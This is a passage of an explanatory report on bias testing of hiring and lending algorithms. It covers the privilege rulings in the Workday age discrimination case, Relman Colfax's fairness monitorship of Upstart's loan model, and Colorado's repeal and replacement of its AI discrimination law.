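In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim. The district court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as close to mere plausibility. The applicants had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, but they shared the central question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin replied that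 widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to leave people uninformed. Law360 reports that she later refused to exclude applicants screened by the newly acquired technology.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected this in March 2026. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts had allowed such claims for years. Lin also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, who had not explained how the software could detect either. In June she let an amended disability claim proceed. It alleges that hiring tools can detect indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. The June ruling also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs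 and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customer is also liable.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs have also asked the court to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which would include applicants without their having to sign up. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them separately, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people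 who joined. If Lin agrees to break up the group, its members would have to sue individually, which few could afford. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### What attorney-client privilege protects

During discovery, a stage before a US civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer if their purpose was to get or give legal advice. The privilege exists because people who fear disclosure will not tell their lawyers the truth, and lawyers need the truth to give good advice.

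The privilege covers the communication but not the facts behind it. Suppose a delivery driver emails his company's lawyer that his brakes failed before a crash. The company can withhold the email, but the driver must still answer under oath if the other side asks whether the brakes failed. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981).

Copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make it privileged, and a document that serves an ordinary business purpose usually isn't privileged even if a lawyer helped to write it. Favro's *AI Governance* describes a copyright case against OpenAI in which one side tried to withhold a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs. The court treated it as a business document, even though lawyers were apparently involved. A client can also lose ("waive") the privilege by showing the material to outsiders or relying on it in court.

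A bias test is hard to classify under these rules because it can combine facts with a lawyer's judgement. A data scientist writes the code that produces a table of selection rates, but somebody has to choose which applicants, groups and time periods it covers. If a lawyer makes those choices, the table may reveal what the lawyer was worried about.

### The order of 29 May 2026

The dispute over Workday's tests began a year before the order. In May 2025 the plaintiffs asked for data on the group membership of people in the datasets used to test the models for bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles the case's discovery disputes, accepted this in her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). That need not contradict Workday's later statements about bias testing, since its lawyers could have assembled separate data. Beeler asked both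 sides for fuller arguments about the company's other audit documents, but the plaintiffs never filed theirs. In her January *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin criticised their lawyers for the delay.

The plaintiffs tried again in April 2026. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an account by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that mainly represents employers, sets out their arguments. They argued that code is an engineering product and that regulations had determined what the tests measured, so assigning a lawyer to a data file could not make it privileged. They also argued that Workday had waived any privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and giving an outside auditor data from a 2023 test of Spotlight.

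Beeler agreed that the tests were relevant but ruled that Workday could withhold the data, the code and the results. In a detailed statement, one of Workday's own lawyers said that lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business, that only people who needed the material for that advice could see it, and that no regulator had received it. Beeler considered this more than "mere direction" by lawyers. She relied on a 2004 case, *Suboh v. BellSouth*, in which the court held that raw data are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking.

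Workday also did not waive the privilege by advertising the tests. In the fact sheet, it said only that it tests for bias, and it had not argued in the lawsuit that the tests showed its tools to be fair. Lin upheld the order on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". That standard of review is deferential, and other courts are free to disagree.

The plaintiffs had also asked for the applications themselves, which would have let their own statistician run a test. Beeler refused this request for a separate reason. A company must produce documents it controls, meaning those it has a legal right to obtain on demand. Workday stores the applications, but under its contracts, customers own their data and can go to court to stop Workday from disclosing the applications. The plaintiffs therefore have to ask the employers. Workday has more than 11,500 customers,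 and some of those the plaintiffs approached told them to ask Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler encouraged the two sides to find a solution together.

The distinction between facts and legal analysis is fair when the other side can obtain the facts and analyse them itself. Here the analysis is privileged, and the facts are held by thousands of companies outside the lawsuit. The plaintiffs are partly responsible for this difficulty, because they had Workday's customer list from October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas (formal demands for evidence from outsiders) by mid-January.

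Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools and the reports could help show whether it knew of possible disparities. Workday had filed some of them with the EEOC and others with the federal office that oversees government contractors. They are a poor substitute for the tests. The standard EEOC report counts employees by job category, sex and race, so it does not show who applied and was rejected, and it does not cover age.

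### How privilege changes the work of testing

Houston Harbaugh calls the order a "roadmap" that other companies can copy. Copying it would change the testers' job from the start. A lawyer would commission the test, define the groups and comparisons, select the data and record that the purpose is legal advice. The data scientist would do the calculations and report to the lawyer. If a lawsuit followed, the company would have to list the withheld documents in a "privilege log", describing them in enough detail for the other side to challenge the decision to withhold them.

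A privileged test can't replace a legally required audit, because a company that prepares material for a regulator will probably lose privilege over it. Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies that need both to run them separately.

| | Test for legal advice | New York City audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | The company's lawyers | The employer or the vendor |
| Who chooses the groups | The lawyers | The city, for the required ratios |
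| Who can read the results | The lawyers and the specialists helping them | Anyone who finds the published summary |
| What happens in a lawsuit | The company can usually withhold it | Applicants can cite it |

Keeping the tests separate also lets the company learn the likely result before it pays for a public audit. It could then fix the tool first, which would help applicants, or limit the audit to a period and a set of jobs in which the tool does well.

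Suppose a data scientist at a vendor tests a matching tool on 2,000 applications, half of them from people over 40. The tool rates 420 of the 1,000 younger applicants "strong" or "good", but only 300 of the 1,000 older ones. The impact ratio is 0.71, and a gap this large would almost never occur by chance in a sample of this size. She suspects that the tool gives too much weight to recently fashionable software skills.

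She shows the table to the lawyer, who decides how much to tell the engineers who built the tool. In an ordinary review she would show it to the engineers herself. Favro warns that a company can lose the privilege by sharing test data, even internally. The lawyer might just tell the engineers to reduce the weight on those skills, but then they would be fixing a fault without knowing its size, and only the data scientist could check whether the fix had worked. If the lawyer gives them the table, they can probably do a better job, but a court may later conclude that the test was part of normal product development.

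She also has to be careful about what she writes. If she tells a colleague in the team's chat that the tool marks down older people, her message is an ordinary business document, which applicants can demand in discovery. It is safer to raise concerns only with the lawyer, but then the engineers and product managers who most need the warning won't hear it from her, and nobody outside the legal team will know if the lawyer ignores it.

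The lawyer may decide that the gap is legally defensible and that the tool needs no change. The data scientist can argue, but she can't publish the results, because the privilege belongs to the company. The lawyer's professional duty is also to the company, and nobody in the process has a duty to the older applicants. The data scientist is left to judge how hard to press and whether to ask for a written explanation of why nothing will change. Anyone who obtained the applications and the tool's ratings could still find the gap.

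### Candid testing and hidden results

Defenders of privilege argue that without it, many companies would test less thoroughly or not at all. A data scientist who expects hostile lawyers to read her report has a reason to leave out the subgroup with the worst results. This argument has some support in New York, where auditors reported that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Bussing acknowledges that a company that looks for problems may find them, but thinks it is better off fixing them than facing a lawsuit like Mobley's. She advises worried companies to involve a lawyer who can help protect the information.

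But companies have a reason to test even without privilege. A disparate impact claim does not depend on what the company knew, so a company that avoids testing can still lose, and it will have harmed more people in the meantime. Privilege protects a company that finds a gap and does nothing as fully as one that fixes it. Outsiders can't tell which is more common because the evidence is privileged.

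Secrecy affects applicants most directly. An applicant who sues for disparate impact may have to identify a less discriminatory alternative, and the best evidence of one could be a vendor's private comparison of two versions of its tool. If that comparison is privileged, the applicant has to work out the alternative without access to the model.

Employers that buy the software have a similar problem, because they can be liable for its results too. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises them to negotiate access to a vendor's bias tests before they sign a contract. A vendor that agrees may waive its privilege by sharing the results. To avoid that, it would need to run a separate test for customers, and a careful buyer should ask whether there is another test that the vendor will not show. Under Beeler's order, a vendor can advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the findings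 private, so a buyer can learn very little from the advertisement.

### California's rules and the price of using a test

California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025, give companies a reason to make their bias tests public. The rules make testing relevant evidence in discrimination claims under state law, though they do not require it. A court can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. It can also consider the absence of testing. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years.

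An employer that wants credit in court for its bias testing has to let the court and the other side examine the tests. Otherwise, the applicants could not check its claim that the tests found no bias. According to Houston Harbaugh, a company that relies on favourable results risks losing privilege over the underlying data. It also cannot safely disclose only its best test. Under the federal rules of evidence, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material may have to disclose other material on the same subject if it would be unfair to consider one without the other.

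Suppose the vendor in the example repaired its tool and a second test gave a ratio of 0.93. The vendor would want to show the court that figure, and under California's rules a prompt repair would count in its favour. But the 0.93 means little without the earlier 0.71, so the applicants would ask for the first test and its date. If the repair came eight months after the first test, everyone the tool marked down in between would learn that the vendor already knew about the gap.

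Workday may face this choice now that the California claims are going ahead. So far it has kept its tests private and has not used them to defend its tools. It helps to start that way, because a company can waive privilege later but can't obtain it for a test it first ran as routine compliance. A cautious lawyer will therefore want to be in charge of the first test. The data scientist can still insist on recording the choice of groups, the result and the response in enough detail for a court to follow, since the company may later want to rely on that record.

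## Upstart: the search for a less discriminatory lending model

Upstart is a US company whose software decides who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Unlike Workday, whose lawyers kept its bias tests private, Upstart let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model and publish the method. The firm's first report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (April 2021), gives the background. Three more reports with the same title followed in November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

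The firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones, and it identified another version that would probably have narrowed the gap. But the firm and Upstart could not agree on how much loss of accuracy would be acceptable in a fairer model.

### Why two groups objected to education data

Upstart opened its lending platform in 2014. Its model assesses each applicant, and a partner bank makes the loan. Upstart (2020) told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, that the bank can keep the loan or pass it on to institutional investors. Upstart therefore needs banks and investors to trust its predictions.

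Most US lenders rely heavily on credit history, and in 2017 the CFPB estimated that 26 million Americans had none. Upstart's model uses more than 1,500 variables, including some about work and education, and the company says this helps it lend to people with short credit histories. Using education data is risky because the college a person attended often correlates with race.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, which campaigns for people with student loans, published a test of Upstart's website. Its researchers had requested quotes on a $30,000 loan for an imaginary 24-year-old in New York, changing only the applicant's college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that the researchers had collected their 26 quotes over two and a half months,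 and that changes in its model and in the credit report they used explained about half of the differences. The Center denied that any relevant change in the credit score had occurred during the test, and Relman Colfax did not take a side in the dispute.

Upstart told a group of senators that it sorted about 2,700 schools into eight groups, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the Center in raising the more general concern that this sorting would carry the racial gaps in test scores over into lending.

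Upstart then dropped the test scores and grouped schools by their graduates' average income. Because income also differs by race, it adjusted the average for schools where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of these schools earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $50,000. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group, so the model treats it like a school outside that group whose graduates earn $55,000. Upstart made these changes before the testing began, and Relman Colfax did not measure their effect.

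### The 2020 agreement

The three organisations signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) on 1 December. It made Relman Colfax an independent monitor, and Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for the work. The fee could not depend on the findings. The agreement also ruled out any attorney-client or other privileged relationship between Upstart and the monitor, so Upstart could not use the monitor's role to claim the privilege that protects Workday's tests.

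Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue it for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue over the lending, but they could not ask a court to enforce Upstart's promise.

The monitor had the final say over the wording of its reports but could not publish Upstart's results on any specific test. The public versions therefore explain the method in unusual detail but omit numbers such as the approval rates for Black and white applicants. For technical help, Relman Colfax's lawyers hired Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician who specialises in measuring discrimination.

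### Estimating race from names and addresses

Outside the mortgage market, US lenders usually don't know their applicants' race. New York City forbids its hiring auditors to infer it, but lenders routinely do so, and the CFPB has said that it does too. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the place where they live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

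The tester starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each group. She multiplies each share by the share of that group's national population that lives in the applicant's area, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 30% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 7 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for white and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 for Black, so the probability that she is Black is 2.1/(0.7 + 2.1), or 75%.

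A tester who assigns people to a group only when the probability is at least 80% would drop this applicant from the analysis. Relman Colfax instead counted such a person as three quarters of a Black applicant and one quarter of a white one, which keeps everybody in the data. But a Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly white suburb would count mainly as white, and errors like this can hide part of a real gap. The monitor considered the estimates for Native American and multiracial people too unreliable to use, so it did not test for disparate impact on those groups.

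Upstart estimated sex from first names and took age from dates of birth, with a dividing line at 62, the age at which US credit rules define a person as elderly. It also supplied the race estimates, which it had already used in its reports to the CFPB.

### Measuring gaps in approvals and prices

Upstart first checks whether an applicant meets the minimum requirements of at least one bank. Its model then predicts how likely the applicant is to default or to repay early, which would cost the lender interest. A pricing program converts the prediction into an annual percentage rate. If that rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, the applicant gets no loan.

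A bank therefore refuses applicants when their interest rate would exceed its maximum. The same predictions can produce a gap in approvals at a bank with a low maximum rate and a gap in interest rates at a bank with a high one. For its first tests, the monitor chose a large partner bank with the highest maximum rate. It also gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, so that differences in what they had requested would not affect the comparison.

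For approvals, the monitor calculated impact ratios comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, women with men, and older people with younger ones. For prices, it used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all the rates. If Black applicants' rates averaged 22% and white applicants' 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the result would be 0.25.

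The monitor looked for alternatives only if a gap was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. It counted a gap as large enough if the impact ratio was below 0.90 or the standardised difference was above 0.30. The 0.90 cutoff is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax argued that the stricter cutoff was reasonable for an automated model, because a lender can change the variables and predict the effect with some precision, which is much harder with most hiring tests.

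A threshold can also make improvement easier. In the monitor's example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A tester who rejected every model that made any group worse off would have to reject this one.

The monitor did not adjust the gaps for credit scores or other measures of creditworthiness. Adjusting them would have shown whether applicants with similar credit got similar treatment. But the monitor would also have had to assume that the credit score was justified, when a different score might predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap.

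In data from the first quarter of 2021, only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Women were slightly less likely to be approved than men, while Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were more likely to be approved than their comparison groups. Relman Colfax again found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in the third quarter of 2021, and Upstart's own figures showed the same in early 2022. By then Hispanic applicants were also at a disadvantage, but their ratio was at least 0.90.

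The price gaps were smaller. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024) states that the monitor found no pricing disparities. Black, Hispanic and female applicants did face somewhat higher rates, but none of the differences exceeded the threshold of 0.30. That threshold determined whether the monitor searched for a remedy, and it also affected how the parties publicly described the result.

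Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The company prefers to compare its model with a more traditional one. Nat Hoopes, its head of public policy, reported that in 2023 Upstart's model approved 116% more Black applicants than the traditional model would have, at rates 34% lower. That may be a large benefit, but it doesn't answer the monitor's question. If a new model doubles approvals for Black applicants from 10% to 20% and for white applicants from 15% to 30%, many more people get loans but the impact ratio stays at 0.67.

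Hoopes has a better objection to the ratio itself. A lender that attracts many applicants whom other lenders would turn away may lend to more Black borrowers than a lender that discourages those applicants from applying, yet have a worse ratio. The monitor did not test Upstart's marketing.

### Testing whether variables stand in for race

A model can discriminate by race without using race as an input if another variable substitutes for it. Lawyers call a variable a close proxy when its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. Using a close proxy is generally disparate treatment, so a lender cannot justify it by showing that the model predicts well.

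Relman Colfax tested for proxies by trying to predict applicants' race from Upstart's variables. It first guessed at random based only on each group's share of borrowers, then trained two kinds of model on all the variables and compared their F1 scores. The F1 score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The monitor later repeated the test for sex and age.

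| Characteristic predicted | Random guessing | Ridge logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The variables barely improved the guesses about race and improved those about sex slightly more, but the monitor judged both gains too small to matter. It also measured how well each variable predicted race on its own. Every variable scored below 0.1 on a scale where statisticians commonly treat 0.3 as a sign of importance.

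Age was different because many ordinary credit variables, such as how long someone has had a credit card, measure time and so partly reveal a borrower's age. To find out whether these variables also carried other information, Relman Colfax trained the model only on borrowers under 62 and then only on those aged 62 or over, each time with and without the suspect variables. A variable that only separated older from younger borrowers should add little within a single age group. These variables still improved the predictions in at least one of the groups, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not close proxies for age.

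The monitor was still uneasy about the year of an applicant's most recent degree. Lenders often cap such variables, for example by recording any account older than ten years as ten years old. Upstart said it already did this and wrote the practice into a formal policy. At the monitor's request, it also applied a stricter cap to non-traditional variables such as graduation year. The monitor had no statistical evidence that the variable was a proxy, so it based this recommendation on its judgement of how a regulator or a court might see the variable.

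The monitor found no evidence of close proxies, but it could not rule them out. A machine-learning model combines its inputs in ways nobody specified, and a combination could stand in for race even if none of its parts does. The monitor's method could not detect such combinations, so the monitor suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its complex model against those of a more interpretable one.

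### Generating alternative models

Because the approval ratio for Black applicants was low, the monitor moved to the last of the three steps in a disparate impact case, the search for a less discriminatory alternative. It built a working copy of Upstart's model and used an optimisation program to try many subsets of its variables. It adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, retrained the model, and recorded its accuracy and the gaps between groups. It then ran promising versions through the pricing and approval stages.

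Race guides the choice among models in this process, but it is never an input to any of them. The finished model therefore applies the same formula to every applicant.

The monitor would not recommend an alternative model that created a new gap for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. The alternative also had to pass a lender's normal quality checks and not perform meaningfully worse than the original. The monitor could test accuracy only on people who had received loans, because nobody knows whether the applicants Upstart turned away would have repaid.

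Upstart judges its models by a confidential error measure. Relman Colfax published how much higher each alternative model's error was than the existing model's, along with estimates of the commercial effect.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
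| Annual return on the loans | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more from either, because it receives a fee for each loan, but its banks and investors would have earned less. The estimates of their losses assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but that model predicted more defaults than occurred, so the losses may be overstated.

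The monitor also asked whether a fairer model would lend to people who could not repay, which would harm them too. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at every level of risk when compared only at predicting default. Model 4 missed more borrowers who would default but wrongly flagged fewer who would repay. The monitor concluded that Model 2 would likely have been a viable alternative and that Model 4 gave up too much accuracy.

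Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 was out of date. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same method for future updates and adopt any alternative that met the conditions. By the time of the final report, the two sides were arguing about a general rule for accepting models, although Upstart's announcement of the report described the dispute as being over a model the monitor had proposed.

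### Two ways to compare accuracy

Upstart measures a model's error by cross-validation. It divides its past loans into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every part, then averages the errors. The errors differ from part to part, so the average is uncertain. With five parts, the monitor estimated a standard error of 10 points, meaning the average from a similar set of loans would fall within 10 points about 68% of the time.

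The monitor proposed accepting a fairer model if its average error fell within that range. It reasoned that Upstart had deployed its existing model knowing that the error might be 10 points higher, and so must consider such a result acceptable for its business. Model 2, at 4.8 points, fell within the range, but Model 4 did not.

Upstart compares two models directly by testing both on the same parts of the data, calculating the difference in error for each part, and checking whether the average difference could be due to chance. An invented example with five parts shows how the two methods can disagree.

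| Part of the data | Existing model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 485 | 491 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 515 | 519 | 4 |
| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The existing model's errors have a standard deviation of 23.7, and dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10.6. The fairer model's average of 505 is within 10.6 points of 500, so under the monitor's rule Upstart should adopt it.

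But the differences vary little. Their standard deviation is 1 and their standard error is 0.45, so the average difference of 5 is about 11 standard errors from zero. Chance is a very poor explanation for that, and under Upstart's rule the company should keep the existing model. The methods disagree because some parts of the data are hard for both models to predict, which makes each model's average uncertain but has little effect on the difference between them.

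Upstart has the better statistical argument about whether the fairer model is less accurate, and in the example it clearly is less accurate. But with enough data, a direct comparison will detect differences too small to affect any business. The monitor wanted to know whether the loss of accuracy would matter once the model was in use.

One of its experiments suggests that such losses can shrink on later loans. The monitor trained a simpler pair of models on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts of the data. The result is encouraging but weak evidence because it covers a single quarter and the monitor had used later data to choose the fairer model's variables.

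The monitor's range is also an imperfect measure of what matters to a business. It narrows as the estimate becomes more precise, so a lender with more data might have to reject an alternative that a smaller lender could accept, even if both would lose the same share of their profits. Relman Colfax calculated that with 15 test results instead of five, the range would be about 5 points. Model 2 would still have passed narrowly.

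### The impasse

Relman Colfax reported in March 2024 that neither side had persuaded the other. Upstart declined to use the monitor's range but had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update, searches for less discriminatory alternatives when an impact ratio is below 0.90, and checks its variables for proxies.

The monitor's main worry was that a rule against any loss of accuracy would make the search pointless. Developers tune a model to do as well as possible on their chosen measure of accuracy, so a fairer version will usually score at least slightly worse. A lender that rejects any loss may search carefully before every update and never adopt anything it finds, a procedure the monitor called "window-dressing".

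Upstart replied that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors who supply the money can take it elsewhere. Hoopes also said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that bank regulators had shown no sign of being comfortable with less accurate default predictions, and he recalled the careless lending before the subprime mortgage crisis. This objection about accuracy is stronger against Model 4 than against Model 2, which predicted default as accurately as the existing model and was less accurate only on the combined measure that includes early repayment.

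Upstart offered its own method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses the gaps that the first one produces and feeds the result back into training to reduce them. Upstart said this could lead to substantial improvements, but the monitor did not check the claim because the monitorship was ending. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use the method mainly when an impact ratio fell below 0.80, and to rely on an older search method between 0.80 and 0.90. The public reports give the ratio for Black applicants only as below 0.90, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new method would have applied to the gap the monitor found.

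The company also proposed a special purpose credit program, a kind of lending that US law allows for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered lower rates to some applicants based on the census area where they lived, if the partner banks agreed to take part. The monitor and the two groups decided they could not collaborate on or endorse it.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Neither calculation determines how much profit a lender should forgo so that more Black applicants get loans. Someone has to decide that, and the law gives only a rough guide. Federal guidance on credit discrimination refers to alternatives that can "reasonably" meet a business need equally well, but the monitor knew of no court that had applied this standard to a comparable model. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

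Some lenders decide in advance how much accuracy they will give up for a fairer model. They might accept a fall of up to 5% on a standard measure, which may be the same loss they tolerate before rebuilding an ageing model. This is consistent, because a lender that ignores a 5% loss in its ordinary work can hardly call it unacceptable when the benefit goes to Black applicants. Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least one point before it will pay for a model update, so it apparently regards smaller differences as unimportant, though a loss of 4.8 points is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

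Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI sells fairness tests, told American Banker that this was "the thorniest, most difficult question in algorithmic fairness right now". He thought reasonable people could disagree and that the uncertainty was keeping fairer models out of use. Stephen Hayes, who led the work at Relman Colfax, responded to the concern about accuracy by saying that lenders already use models whose performance varies. He said you are "probably kidding yourself" if you think half a percent on a test will determine whether a loan book makes money.

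Hayes wanted regulators to give guidance, and two consumer organisations asked the CFPB to require lenders to search for less discriminatory models. Several other experts told American Banker that lenders would try to game any fixed measure of accuracy or fairness. The 2026 change to US credit rules withdrew the duty to test for unequal outcomes, which left lenders with less reason to search.

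## Colorado and the US federal agencies: the duty to test for unequal outcomes withdrawn

When Relman Colfax asked Upstart to look for fairer models, US credit rules still recognised disparate impact. In 2026 the federal government removed it from those rules and withdrew much of its guidance on unequal outcomes in hiring. Colorado repealed a law that would have required companies to check their AI systems for discrimination every year. Discrimination is still illegal, and a company can lose a lawsuit over unequal outcomes. But in most of the country no regulator requires companies to test for them, so compliance staff have to decide whether to do so.

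### What Colorado's 2024 law would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from using AI.

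An employer with a résumé-screening tool would have had to write a programme for managing the risk of discrimination, naming the staff responsible. It would then have had to complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its data, the metrics for evaluating it, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk. The employer would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool. It would also have had to review the tool annually for discrimination and report any it found to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

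Under the act as passed (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), an employer that followed these procedures would have been presumed, in any enforcement case, to have used reasonable care. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the tool on their own data.

The act set no measure of fairness and no threshold. Its list of protected characteristics included limited English proficiency, reproductive health and veteran status as well as race and sex. Employers rarely hold data on most of these, so the person writing the assessment would have had to decide which to test statistically and which to assess only by reasoning about how the tool works.

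The duty to report discrimination required a harder judgement. Suppose the annual review found an impact ratio of 0.71 for applicants over 40. That gap is unlawful only if the employer cannot justify the tool or has refused a less discriminatory alternative. Somebody would have had to decide whether the company had "discovered" discrimination, which would have started the 90-day reporting period. A data scientist could calculate the ratio, but a lawyer would probably have made the decision, and would have had good reason to conclude that the gap was defensible.

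The act did make candid assessments less risky. The attorney general could demand them, but a company that handed them over would not have waived attorney-client privilege, and the public could not have obtained them through an open records request.

No company has had to defend itself under these duties, and probably none will. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce the act over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May.

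### What the replacement keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the law.

| Duty of a company that uses the tool | 2024 act | 2026 act |
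|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme | Required | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly and after substantial changes | None |
| Review for discrimination | Yearly | None |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
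| Explanation of a bad outcome | Main reasons, and how the tool contributed | Description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required for factual errors, but not for scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

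The 2026 act still covers more tools than New York City's law does. It applies to a score that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, whereas New York's law doesn't cover a score that counts for no more than the interview.

The most demanding duty that remains is human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the tool, must consider the original evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. If an employer rejects 5,000 applicants and a tenth of them ask for a review, 500 reviews at 20 minutes each take about 167 hours, or four weeks for one person. A compliance officer has to decide whether that is "commercially reasonable". The attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January, which may help with that decision.

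Developers must tell their customers about a tool's known limitations and risks, but they have no duty to look for others. A developer that has never compared selection rates across groups therefore has no known gap to disclose.

Both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, and complying with the new act is not a defence. In the Workday case, a judge had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable. Colorado's act explicitly allows vendor liability, provided the customer used the tool as the vendor intended. The act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises reviewing contracts with AI vendors immediately.

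Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### The dispute over the Colorado duties

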